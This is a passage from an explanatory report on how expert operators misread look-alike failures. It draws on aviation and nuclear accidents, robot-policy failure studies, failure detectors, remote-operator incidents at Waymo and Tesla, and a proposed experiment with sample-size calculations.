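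Hindsight is also a problem. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) argues that "human error" is a judgement people make after an event, usually because it ended badly or nearly did. It describes an elderly patient who needed urgent surgery to remove a blood clot from an arm. The patient showed signs of heart failure, and the anaesthetist seems to have assumed that there was too much fluid in the circulation, as there often is in heart failure. But very high blood sugar and an earlier dose of a drug that increases urine output had left the patient short of fluid. A treatment for high blood pressure then lowered the pressure much further than the anaesthetist intended. The patient survived, but tests showed that a heart attack had occurred at some point during the emergency treatment and surgery.

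This is a clear example of a look-alike situation, and the blood sugar and the drug were the cues that distinguished it from the familiar one. Anaesthetists who reviewed the case thought the circumstances should have raised questions about the patient's fluid level, but they already knew the case had gone badly. The doctors who first saw the patient had apparently overlooked the same problem, which suggests it was less obvious at the time. Knowing the outcome had a similar effect on the pilots in Walmsley's third experiment.

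An investigator who knows what went wrong can pick out the one reading that mattered. At Kegworth, the commander had at least 14 engine readings on the display while he was flying the aircraft by hand and trying to identify a problem he had never practised. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. In such cases, calling a cue "visible" means only that someone could have seen it.

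The cockpit recordings from Kegworth establish that the crew believed the right engine was faulty, and hindsight does not undermine findings like this. It mainly distorts judgements about how easily the crew could have known better. Those judgements are better based on what other people do when they face the same cues without knowing the outcome.

### A controlled test at Halden

An experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway made that comparison with nuclear crews. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) used it in *International HRA Empirical Study* to check methods that engineers rely on to predict human error in nuclear plants. Fourteen crews of three licensed operators worked in a realistic control-room simulator. Every crew faced both a plain and a more complex version of the same fault, in a partly randomised order to limit practice effects.

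The fault was a burst tube in a steam generator. These tubes carry radioactive water from the reactor through a separate supply of clean water, which boils to drive the turbine. When a tube bursts, reactor water leaks into the clean side, and the crew must work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it. In the plain version, radiation alarms on the clean side pointed to the leak.

In the complex version, a large steam pipe broke at almost the same time. Valves closed automatically in response, which kept radioactive steam away from some detectors, and the experimenters disabled the remaining radiation indications. The broken pipe was a real, recognisable fault that could explain much of what the operators saw. The main sign that something else was wrong was an unexpected rise in one steam generator's water level.

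| | Plain version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed to identify and isolate the leaking generator | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews that succeeded in time | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Range of times | About 10 to 21 minutes | About 20 to 45 minutes |

The crews did much worse in the complex version despite having five more minutes. The fastest crew in the complex version took about as long as the slowest crew in the plain version. Because the same people faced both versions, differences in skill between crews cannot explain the gap. The experimenters also chose the cases in advance, so the results do not have the selection problem that affects accident investigations.

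The share of the delay caused by misrecognition is less certain. A crew dealing with two faults has more to do, and the written procedures for a broken steam pipe take time to work through. Some crews may have suspected a burst tube early but waited for firmer evidence before isolating a generator. The timing of their actions doesn't show what they believed at each point. All the crews that missed the limit eventually isolated the generator, so their failures were delays rather than permanent misreadings.

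The complex version added a familiar fault that could mislead, but it also removed helpful cues. A burst tube with no radiation alarms might be hard to identify even without a broken steam pipe. A third version, with the alarms disabled but no broken pipe, would have helped to separate the two effects.

Lois and colleagues also found that differences in crews' teamwork, communication, sense of urgency and willingness to act on knowledge rather than wait for a procedure could substantially affect performance. The same trait could help or hinder a crew, depending on the situation. With only 14 crews, the study couldn't measure how often rare errors occur. For example, under most of the prediction methods, the chance of failing one of the simpler tasks would be about one in 1,000.

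The accidents are good evidence for the first of the four claims, that experts err on look-alikes. The simulator study also supports the second, that they err more on look-alikes than on typical cases, if a late diagnosis counts as an error. All the operators at Halden were licensed, so the study cannot show whether novices would have done better or worse, or taken longer to settle on the wrong explanation.

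Kegworth allows a small comparison between two pilots in the same cockpit. The first officer, who had a quarter of the commander's flight hours and had been flying jets for only six months, named the wrong engine within 19 seconds, and the commander accepted it. This doesn't suggest that the more experienced pilot was more prone to the error, but it is hardly evidence against that, because the commander was busy flying the aircraft and there is no record of which engine he would have chosen on his own.

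## How can a learned robot policy fail in ways that look familiar?

Investigators traced the shuddering at Kegworth to a broken fan blade. A learned policy's odd behaviour is harder to trace, because nobody programmed its movements and the same pause or missed grasp can come from the camera image, the instruction, the training data or the arm. Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, or on harder versions of it.

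### Moved cameras and worn joints

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of them, plus a version of one without its wrist camera.

| | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Objects rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 61% | 70% |
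| π0-FAST | 86% | 66% | 25% | 63% | 70% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 60% | 37% | 82% | 77% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95% | 17% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

A scene looks much the same to a person after someone nudges the camera, so an operator would have little reason to connect the nudge with the robot's pause ten minutes later. Newer policies can also fail when the camera moves. The one in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds 89% of the time with reworded instructions but only 10% of the time after the camera position changes.

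Mechanical faults can produce similar behaviour even when the policy's commands are sensible. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm at a time. The success rate of π0.5, the successor to π0, fell from 97% to an average of about 48%, ranging from 0% to 87% depending on the joint. Greatly increasing the friction in a joint instead lowered the success rate to an average of 61%, although the tasks were still physically possible.

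These faults can also cause policy errors. If the arm doesn't move as commanded, the next camera image shows it in a position unlike those in the policy's training, and the policy has to act from there. Jo and colleagues tested this by locking a joint and then releasing it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even though the arm was working normally again.

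Less dramatic wear may be harder to spot, because someone watching a video could easily mistake a weak arm for a hesitant policy. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) simulated hot motors, and one policy's success at lifting an object fell from 100% to 40%. Their simulation was not calibrated to a particular robot, so the size of the drop is only illustrative. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that calibration errors, communication jitter and motor delays caused large failures on a real robot too.

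### The right movement for the wrong task

Some failures are more deceptive because they look like success. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that was told to put a plate on a cabinet. It instead picked up a bowl with a clean grasp and put that on the cabinet, as it had in training.

Chen and colleagues ran the robot policy π0.5 through 381 tests with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, the arm performed a familiar task or a mixture of familiar tasks. It did roughly what the new situation required in 27%, and its movement was completely incoherent in only 4%. When the arm performs familiar tasks in the wrong situation, its movement may look normal. The tests were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the 69% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary work.

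In nine tests, the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm went to whichever object was now in the target's usual place. It adjusted for the shift, so the policy was not just replaying a recording. Such smooth correction would probably reassure an operator. In the cup example, an arm that steers accurately towards the jar would look as competent as one that steers towards the cup.

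Researchers disagree about how much the instruction matters. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave policies new instructions in familiar scenes. One policy, π0.5, completed the requested task 13% of the time and the task it had learned in that scene 61% of the time. With no instruction, it still completed 52% of the standard LIBERO tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that policies moved in nearly the same way when random letters replaced the instruction. When they removed the object, a policy grasped at empty air.

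Chen and colleagues argue that the instruction does affect behavior by selecting which learned movement the policy performs. When they replaced π0.5's internal state with one computed for another task, the arm ended up nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs.

These findings are compatible if policies rely on whatever identified the task in training. In most LIBERO task groups, the scene alone identifies the task. One group has ten tasks that share a scene, and π0.5 succeeded there only 10% of the time without an instruction. An operator therefore can't assume that a policy that ignores its instruction in one workplace will ignore it in another.

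Showing operators where a policy's attention is might not help much. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that the attention π0.5 links to an object's name follows the object when it moves, but the instruction can still trigger a familiar movement. This is roughly similar to how the radiologists looked at the gorilla without noticing it.

### Telling the causes apart

Some failures give clearer clues. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), a robot that follows plans from a language model may keep trying to pick up an object that has fallen off the table. *SAFE* (2025) shows policies that miss a grasp and go on to make the placing movement with an empty gripper. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) found that when a policy stalls, its commands shrink almost to zero. That would distinguish a stalled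 policy from a stuck joint, where the commands continue but the arm doesn't follow them. *CAPABLE* (2026) uses the relationship between commands and responses to estimate what each motor can still do.

The assumptions in the table are guesses about what an experienced operator would think, because these studies tested policies, not operators. Some of the checks are also suggestions that follow from the studies but were not tested in them.

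| What the operator sees | Likely assumption | Other possible causes | What would separate them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm pauses above an object | It is lining up a grasp | Moved camera, stalled policy, stuck joint | Compare the policy's camera image with one from a successful run. Check whether it is still sending commands. | Fei and colleagues; Ma and colleagues; Jo and colleagues |
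| The arm keeps reaching for the same place | It narrowly missed and will succeed next time | The object has fallen or moved, and the policy is reaching for its usual position | Check that the object is there. On a later run, put it back in its usual place. | Hasegawa and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| The arm misses an object and moves on | It was a clumsy grasp, and the arm will go back | The policy is continuing a learned sequence | Check whether the gripper closed further than the object would allow. | *SAFE* |
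| The arm moves smoothly to an object | The task is going well | Wrong object, or a familiar task instead of the requested one | Compare the object with the instruction. On a later run, remove the object that the familiar task uses. | Chen and colleagues; Fang and colleagues |
| The movement is weak or drifts | The policy is uncertain | Heat, low voltage, friction, delay | Check motor readings and the gap between commanded and actual movement. | Sagar and Senanayake; *CAPABLE* |

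Fang and colleagues removed the familiar task's object, which raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40% across three policies. Removing the object is a useful check after a failure, but an operator can't do it halfway through a task.

Other cues never appear on the video. If the only sign of a hot motor is a temperature reading that the operator doesn't have, experts and novices will both have to guess. A display that included the missing information could help. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) gave the operator of a conventional bolting robot live plots of force and torque alongside the camera view. They tested it with misaligned parts, a wrong estimate of a bolt's position and a broken bolt driver, each of which needs a different response.

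### Automatic failure detectors

A detector could warn the operator without relying on recognition. *SAFE* trains a small network on successful and failed runs to produce a failure score from the policy's internal state at each step. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the range expected in a successful run.

Researchers usually measure such detectors by the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, where 50% is chance. The better version of the *SAFE* detector averaged 78% on unseen tasks in simulation. Ma and colleagues trained the main version of their *FailureSpot* detector on three tasks and tested it on seven others. It scored 82% with π0 and 83% with π0-FAST, but did no better than chance with OpenVLA (50%).

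These scores give credit even for alarms raised after the failure has happened. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used a stricter measure that counts only alarms raised by the time the failure begins. On this measure, random alarms would score about 20 out of 100. Their detector scored between 39 and 48 on unseen tasks in simulation and 26 on a real robot, though the real-robot figure is noisy because they had few runs.

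Failures are also much more common in these tests than they should be in a working system. If p is the share of runs that fail, t the share of failures that trigger an alarm and f the share of successful runs that trigger one, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a detector catches 60% of failures and gives a false alarm in 20% of successful runs. In one of Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated test sets, 58% of runs failed, so about 81% of this detector's alarms would be correct. If only 5% of runs failed, about 14% of its alarms would be correct, and operators might learn to ignore it, as many pilots did with the older vibration gauges.

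Some detectors may also miss the failures that are most likely to fool people. *FailureSpot* starts by learning from signs of abnormal movement, such as freezing, swinging or sudden changes of plan, and a clean grasp of the wrong object has none of these. Podolinsky and colleagues tested their own version of the detector with GR00T, a policy from NVIDIA. On the stricter measure, the detector scored 45 on unseen tasks from a set where 2% of failures involved the wrong object, and 20 to 26 on unseen tasks from a set where 37% did. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

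Identifying the type of failure is harder still. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector to choose among ten types, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. On unseen simulated tasks, its first choice was up to 79% more accurate than always naming the most common type. But that baseline scores only about 10%, because the measure gives each type equal weight, so the detector was right roughly a fifth of the time at best. On a real robot, it beat the baseline by just 8%. Even a correct choice would not identify the cause, since a grasp can miss because of a moved camera or a worn joint.

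### When experience goes stale

An operator's stored cases are useful only while the policy behaves as it did when the operator learned them. An update can change that behaviour while the robot looks the same, much as new rules changed a familiar game for the bridge experts.

Chen and colleagues trained a policy for a real robot arm with demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. At unseen object positions, it succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, compared with 3 of 40 for a policy trained with the same number of ordinary demonstrations. An operator who had learned to expect failure whenever someone moved an object would need to unlearn that. Retraining can also reduce performance. In simulation, an early version of their added data cut success on ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%.

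Behaviour can change even if the policy stays the same. Fang and colleagues left π0.5 unaltered but added a second model that strengthens the influence of the instruction, and the arm then did the old task in 36% of runs, down from 61%. Wear can also change behaviour without any change in software. Sagar and Senanayake cite a two-armed robot whose success dropped sharply within weeks, which its developers blamed on a few worn joints.

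The kind of failure can change too. In the *FailureSpot* tests, π0 often repeated failed grasps, π0-FAST tended to swing its arm too far, and OpenVLA tended to stall. These are different policies rather than successive versions of one, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about updates. But an operator who moved from π0 to OpenVLA might mistake a stall for a pause before another attempt.

The exemplar model suggests that old cases could mislead an operator for a long time. Suppose an operator overlooks the gripper's width and remembers 1,000 pauses that were hesitations and 5 that led to the wrong object. After an update, the two kinds of pause become equally common. If all memories count equally, the operator would have to see about 985 more pauses before the model's probability of "hesitation" fell to 75%. For a novice who had seen ten hesitations and one wrong object, it would fall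 to 75% after seven more pauses. Real operators would probably adapt faster, especially if someone told them about the update, because recent and surprising cases tend to be more memorable.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that these policies retain earlier skills well as they learn new tasks, so an operator's memories of successful runs would still be useful after such an update. The remaining failures, however, may look different or have different causes than before.

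### Predicting where a policy will fail

People may also predict failures badly because they judge a robot's abilities as they would a person's. A person who can follow a request in several wordings can usually follow a request for a different object, but a robot policy may not. When Fei and colleagues changed the target, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, even for a policy that had handled rewording well. They concluded that it had done so by largely ignoring the words. *RobustVLA* instead found its baseline policies highly sensitive to synonyms and word order, so an operator can't count on tolerance of rewording either.

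These experiments measured how policies perform but didn't test how well people can predict that performance. To test this, researchers could show operators a policy's successful runs, ask them to predict its success rate after each kind of change, and compare the predictions with the measured rates. Experienced operators might predict better than novices if they have learned that a moved camera matters more than a new tablecloth. The comparison would be most informative if repeated after a policy update.

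An operator who knows the training tasks might also recognise when a robot starts a familiar task at the wrong time, such as the bowl task when the instruction was to move a plate. Chen and colleagues asked a second person to label 117 of their runs, and the two labellers largely agreed on which ones followed familiar behaviour (κ = 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they were judging completed runs, so their agreement doesn't show how early in a run someone could recognise the behaviour.

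### Failures that need no diagnosis

Many failures are obvious, and an operator can stop the robot without knowing the cause. Podolinsky and colleagues used a video-reading AI model to sort GR00T's failures into types.

| Share of failures | Simulated tasks (LIBERO-X) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or insecure grasp | 9% | 57% |
| Stuck or making no progress | 14% | 12% |
| Object knocked over, pushed away or dropped | 11% | 9% |
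| Object placed badly | 10% | 11% |
| Wrong object | 37% | 1% |
| Wrong destination | 12% | 0% |
| Other types | 7% | 9% |

On the real robot, the first three types made up 78% of failures, and they should be easy to see. Choosing the wrong object or destination accounted for about half of the failures in simulation but only 1% on the real robot. The real robot did just eight tasks, though, and its developers had trained it on all of them, so wrong choices would probably be more common in a workplace where people keep giving it new instructions.

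A failure can also become visible too late to prevent the damage. Anyone watching the cup fall can see that something went wrong, but stopping the arm then won't save the cup. Stopping earlier does little harm if the arm is empty and nothing else depends on it. If the arm is holding something heavy or working beside a moving conveyor, the operator needs to know more before deciding whether to stop.

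The cause also matters when the operator decides what to do next. Podolinsky and colleagues rescued one run by pausing the policy before the gripper missed a toy mushroom, nudging the arm towards the mushroom and letting the policy continue. In another, they nudged the arm towards the correct compartment before it put a bowl in the wrong one. An operator who mistook the second problem for a shaky grip might steady the bowl and let the arm carry on to the wrong compartment. If the problem is a stiff joint, restarting the policy will probably lead to the same failure.

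## Would experienced robot operators misread a new failure sooner than novices?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would show experienced and novice operators the same new but familiar-looking failure of a learned policy, and record what each person first thought was happening and when. Existing studies of robot operators mostly measure when people step in, how well they steer, or whether they can act on a robot's request for help.

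*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) uses "expert" and "novice" to describe what helpers could see on the screen, not how experienced they were. In a repair task, for instance, the experts saw the names of the robot's parts and the novices saw the same parts without names. The experts successfully carried out 76.2% of a failing robot's requests, compared with 47.9% for the novices. This shows that people help better when they have more information, but it doesn't directly test the effect of experience.

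### Who steps in first

The closest evidence on experience comes from the tunnel simulation by Jiang and colleagues. Of their 27 participants, 11 were novices and 11 were intermediates, who knew some robotics but were new to the simulator. The other five were experienced and had used the simulator for one to five years.

Every participant supervised the robot in four scenarios, each with a planned failure. The robot got stuck in a narrow tunnel in the first, at a dead end in the second and near an obstacle in the fourth. In the third, it kept moving but chose a tunnel it had already explored over a new one. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so participants saw the same run until they stepped in. The run ended when a participant placed a waypoint, the spot the robot should drive to. The researchers later continued the simulation from that point to see how much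 of the tunnels the robot would have covered.

| | Novices | Intermediates | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they stepped in | Earliest | Later, nearer the planned failure | Later, nearer the planned failure |
| Area covered afterwards | No clear difference from the robot alone | More than novices or the robot alone | The most, though only marginally more than intermediates |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.17 | 6.8 |

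Judging from the published sums of squares, novices stepped in very roughly a minute before the others. Only 19 people rated their confidence, but among them novices were about as confident as experienced operators, although the novices' waypoints did not reliably help. In the first scenario, novices and intermediates tended to send the robot into the narrow tunnel, apparently without realising that it would have trouble there. Experienced operators more often directed it away from where it was failing.

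The study's design doesn't support the conclusion that novices recognise failures sooner. The robot also slowed down or hesitated at places where it later recovered. Anyone who stepped in there ended the run before the planned failure, so they were early because they had reacted to something else.

Suppose novices step in at 60% of all pauses and experienced operators at 20%, and neither group can tell a harmless pause from a serious one. The novices will catch three times as many serious failures, but they will also interrupt three times as many runs that would have been fine. A study that counted only the serious failures would make the novices look more perceptive.

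The third scenario is the closest in the study to a look-alike failure, because a robot driving smoothly down the wrong tunnel looks much like one driving down the right tunnel. Only a few participants recognised the mistake and corrected it, and the robot covered more ground on its own than it did after people stepped in. But the wrong turn came near the end of the run, so many people had probably stepped in before then. One intermediate participant said they stepped in during this scenario because the robot was stuck against a wall, which was not the planned failure. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of the participants who noticed the wrong turn were experienced.

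### Two readings of the same patience

Experienced operators may wait because they know that the robot usually recovers on its own. One of them thought they had still been too hasty in the second scenario, and that with more patience "the system looked like it would have reverted to the most efficient task". Coverage was also better after experienced operators stepped in, which fits this explanation.

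The same patience could also be a habit that delays their response to a failure that only looks recoverable. The participant who mentioned the wall made it a rule to wait 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. This rule works as long as the robot's problems stay the same.

An invented example shows how one piece of knowledge can produce both effects. Suppose 95% of a robot's pauses end on their own, after 10 seconds on average, and the other 5% never end. If the chance of recovery is constant from moment to moment, the probability that a pause is permanent after t seconds is

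0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · exp(−t/10))

After 20 seconds, the chance that a pause is permanent is 28%, and it passes 50% only at about 30 seconds. An operator who knows these figures is right to wait. A novice who assumes that half of all pauses are permanent will want to act at once, which is usually a mistake.

Now suppose a software update makes half of the pauses permanent, so the novice's guess happens to be correct. An operator who still relies on the old figures will again wait about 30 seconds before concluding that a pause is probably permanent, and by then the true probability is 95%.

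A longer wait alone therefore can't distinguish knowledge from habit. A more informative test would be whether experienced operators wait less when a distinguishing cue is present. In the cup example, an operator who gives the arm 30 seconds when its gripper is at the normal width, but only five when it is too wide, is using knowledge about the robot. One who waits 30 seconds in both cases may be missing the cue or treating it as unimportant.

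### How firm the tunnel result is

Only five of the operators were experienced, so one or two unusual people could have changed that group's averages. These five had also practised on the simulator used in the test, so their advantage may not come from experience with robots in general.

The statistical analysis probably overstates the evidence too. Jiang and colleagues report 96 residual degrees of freedom, which equals the 108 observations (27 people in four scenarios) minus the 12 combinations of group and scenario. This suggests that they treated four responses from one person as though they came from four different people. A comparison between groups should be based on how much the 27 people differ from one another, which gives 24 degrees of freedom.

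How much this matters depends on how consistent people are. If r is the correlation between the same person's intervention times in different scenarios, the test statistic for expertise falls from the reported 5.35 to roughly

5.35 / (1 + 3r)

With 24 degrees of freedom, the statistic for timing has to exceed about 3.40 to be significant at the usual level, so the correlation between tunnels, r, has to be below about 0.19. People who are impatient in one tunnel are probably impatient in the next, so the true correlation could easily be higher. For the position of the waypoints, the reported statistic is 3.40, which is borderline even if r is zero. The difference in timing may well be real, since it fits what participants said about their reasons, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 implies.

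The study also provides little evidence about learned policies, since the robot navigated from a map. The robot's failures were mostly obvious once it got stuck, and nobody designed them to resemble harmless behaviour.

### Taking over from a robot arm

The best data on when people step in to correct a learned policy come from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). Eight people watched a simulated robot arm learn three manipulation tasks and took control when they thought it needed help. The researchers trained a separate model for each task to estimate, at every moment, how close the arm was to succeeding.

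People tended to take over after the arm's progress had stalled or reversed, and the quality of its latest action made little difference. A simple rule based on recent progress caught 61% of takeovers in held-out test data. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers, compared with 8.4% for random guesses, so stalled progress is far from the whole explanation. The participants' job was to step in when the arm was failing or making too little progress, so some of this pattern may reflect the job rather than a natural tendency.

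If operators do rely mainly on stalled progress, they will be slow to notice a failure in which the arm appears to be making progress. An arm that reaches smoothly for the wrong object, such as the jar behind the cup, doesn't stall until it has grasped it. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because they recorded what people did and not what they thought was going wrong.

In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took over. Some participants may have misunderstood the problem, but other explanations are possible. They steered with a 3D mouse, which is an awkward way to move an arm, and they sometimes had a different but workable approach in mind, such as grasping an object from the other side. All eight were already familiar with remote control, so there is no comparison with novices.

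*I3L* (2026) had only three operators, with different amounts of experience, correct a robot arm as it learned to hang mugs. Over three rounds of training, the cumulative share of time under human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The second operator initially took over about twice as much as either of the others. With individual differences that large, a comparison between a few experts and a few novices could easily come out either way by chance.

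Experience clearly helps with another part of the job, controlling the vehicle. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, a 2025 study, found that a safety driver had to intervene significantly more often when the remote driver had less than 200 km of experience. New remote drivers also tended to misjudge acceleration. Someone who has overcome these control problems can still misread a situation and then drive very competently based on that misreading.

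### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in which a remote operator for Waymo, a driverless taxi company, gave a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the law required traffic in both directions to stop.

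The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo system sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the Waymo car's direction. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another car followed it, and nobody was hit.

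The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB has not established why. The agent may have misrecognized the scene, because buses often stop without loading children and moving traffic is normally a sign that drivers don't have to wait. The four passing cars could therefore have made this look like an ordinary stationary bus. But the agent might also have missed the lights, seen a poor or delayed picture, misunderstood the prompt or pressed the wrong button. Pressing the wrong button would be a slip rather than misrecognition, and a poor picture might have misled anyone, regardless of experience.

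The published account doesn't include the agent's level of experience either. A veteran who had answered "No" to hundreds of similar prompts might have expected to do so again, much as people in laboratory searches miss targets that rarely appear. A new agent might not have known what to look for. The case shows that a person can turn a vehicle's correct response into a wrong one, but not whether experience makes that more or less likely.

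The five other drivers who passed the bus were there in person, so remoteness isn't needed to explain why someone would pass it. However, some of those drivers may have understood the signals and ignored them.

The wider pattern of school bus violations mainly concerns Waymo's software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a fix in November 2025. The regulator describes a defect in which a car could slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it anyway. This could easily mislead a person supervising the car, because a car that stops for a bus looks as if it has recognised the bus and will wait. An operator who had heard about the fix might have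 even less reason to keep watching.

### Crashes under remote control

Waymo's agents give advice that the car can accept or reject. Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the car themselves. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three crashes under their control. In July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a third was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

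*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead newsletter, 2026) counted five such crashes in federal data by late November. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the operator took over.

We can't work out from these crashes how often remote operators make mistakes. Crash reports cover only collisions, so every remote intervention in them ended in one, as Electrek remarks. Tesla doesn't publish how many times its operators have taken over without trouble. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox, but that is weak evidence of their staff's skill if those staff don't normally drive the cars.

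It is also unclear whether any of the five operators misrecognised anything. The operator in Houston may have understood that the car was stuck but been unable to see the stump. Tesla's reports, as Electrek and Motorhead describe them, don't include the operators' experience or what they thought they were looking at.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Most of the methods needed for a direct test already exist. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) used videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a bottle in a bin. In one, the gripper fails to open and pushes the bottle, and in another, the arm moves towards the bottle and freezes. In others, the arm completes a different task, such as throwing away a stapler. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), participants watched simulated failures, named the cause of each and suggested a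 solution. A direct test would combine these methods and compare experienced operators with novices.

It would use four kinds of clip.

| Clip | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | The arm pauses above the cup, then grasps it. | Shows how often people report a fault that isn't there |
| Familiar failure | The arm pauses, closes too early and misses the cup. | Checks that the experienced group really is better at the ordinary job |
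| Look-alike | The arm pauses with its gripper too wide, then reaches for the jar. | The main test |
| Plainly new failure | The arm turns away from the table and keeps rotating. | Shows whether experienced people do worse with anything new |

Participants would press a key as soon as they thought they knew what the arm was doing. The clip would freeze while they gave their diagnosis and rated their confidence, then continue, and they would press the key again if they changed their minds. The key presses would show how long they took to make the first diagnosis and how long they took to revise it. "Something I haven't seen before" would have to count as an answer, since it may be the best one for a new failure.

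Asking people for a diagnosis may itself make them more careful. To check this, the experimenters could have some participants watch the clip without pressing anything, then stop it once at a random moment and ask what was happening. The answers would also show what share of each group was misreading the failure at any given time.

Afterwards, everyone would look at still pictures of the gripper and say whether it was wider than usual. Anyone who couldn't see the difference would have a problem with their eyesight or screen rather than with recognition.

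Choosing the clips is the hardest part. If experimenters keep only the clips that fool experienced operators in a trial run, they are bound to find that these operators are easily fooled. It would be better to install an updated policy that nobody in the study has worked with, record all its failures over some period, and have people not otherwise involved in the study decide which ones resemble familiar events. The failures would then be new to both groups, and the results would be relevant to failures that really happen.

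If experienced operators do better than novices on familiar failures, worse on new failures that resemble them, and no worse on plainly new ones, this reversal probably means that resemblance to past cases is misleading them. If they do worse on every kind of new failure, they may be relying too heavily on a fixed list of causes. They might also name the wrong cause sooner than novices but correct it sooner and end up more accurate. The answer to this section's question would then be yes, but employers would still have good reason to prefer experienced operators.

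Even a clear reversal would leave some doubt about the cause, because people who stay in the job for years may differ from beginners in age, boldness or training. The training experiment suggested earlier would reduce that doubt by randomly giving some novices many more familiar cases than others. It could not reproduce years of work, so the two experiments would complement each other.

### How many operators it would take

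Suppose that 60% of experienced operators and 40% of novices misread a look-alike at first. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96·√(2·p̄·(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁·(1 − p₁) + p₂·(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the two terms in the square brackets are 1.386 and 0.582. Their sum squared is 3.87, and dividing that by 0.2², or 0.04, gives 96.8. The study would need about 97 people in each group, with each person judging one look-alike.

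| Misreadings, experienced and novice | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 24 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 |
| 55% and 45% | 392 |

A study with five experienced operators and 11 novices, as in the tunnel simulation, would have roughly a one in ten chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%. Failure to find a reversal would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

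Novices are easier to recruit, so a study could add more of them to make up for having fewer experienced operators. Sixty experienced operators and about 250 novices would give the same statistical power as 97 of each. With fewer than about 49 experienced operators, no number of novices would give that much power.

Showing each person several look-alikes is the other obvious saving. If each person judges k of them, and r is now the correlation between one person's errors on different clips, the number needed becomes

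97 · (1 + (k − 1)·r) / k

If each person sees eight look-alikes, with a correlation of 0.3 between that person's answers, each group needs 38 people. Ignoring the correlation would give 12, which repeats the mistake of counting one person's answers as if they came from several people. Repetition also changes what the experiment measures. Someone who has just been fooled by one look-alike will examine the next pause much more closely, as some of the chess players may have done after their first false checkmate. The main analysis should therefore probably use only the first look-alike each person sees.

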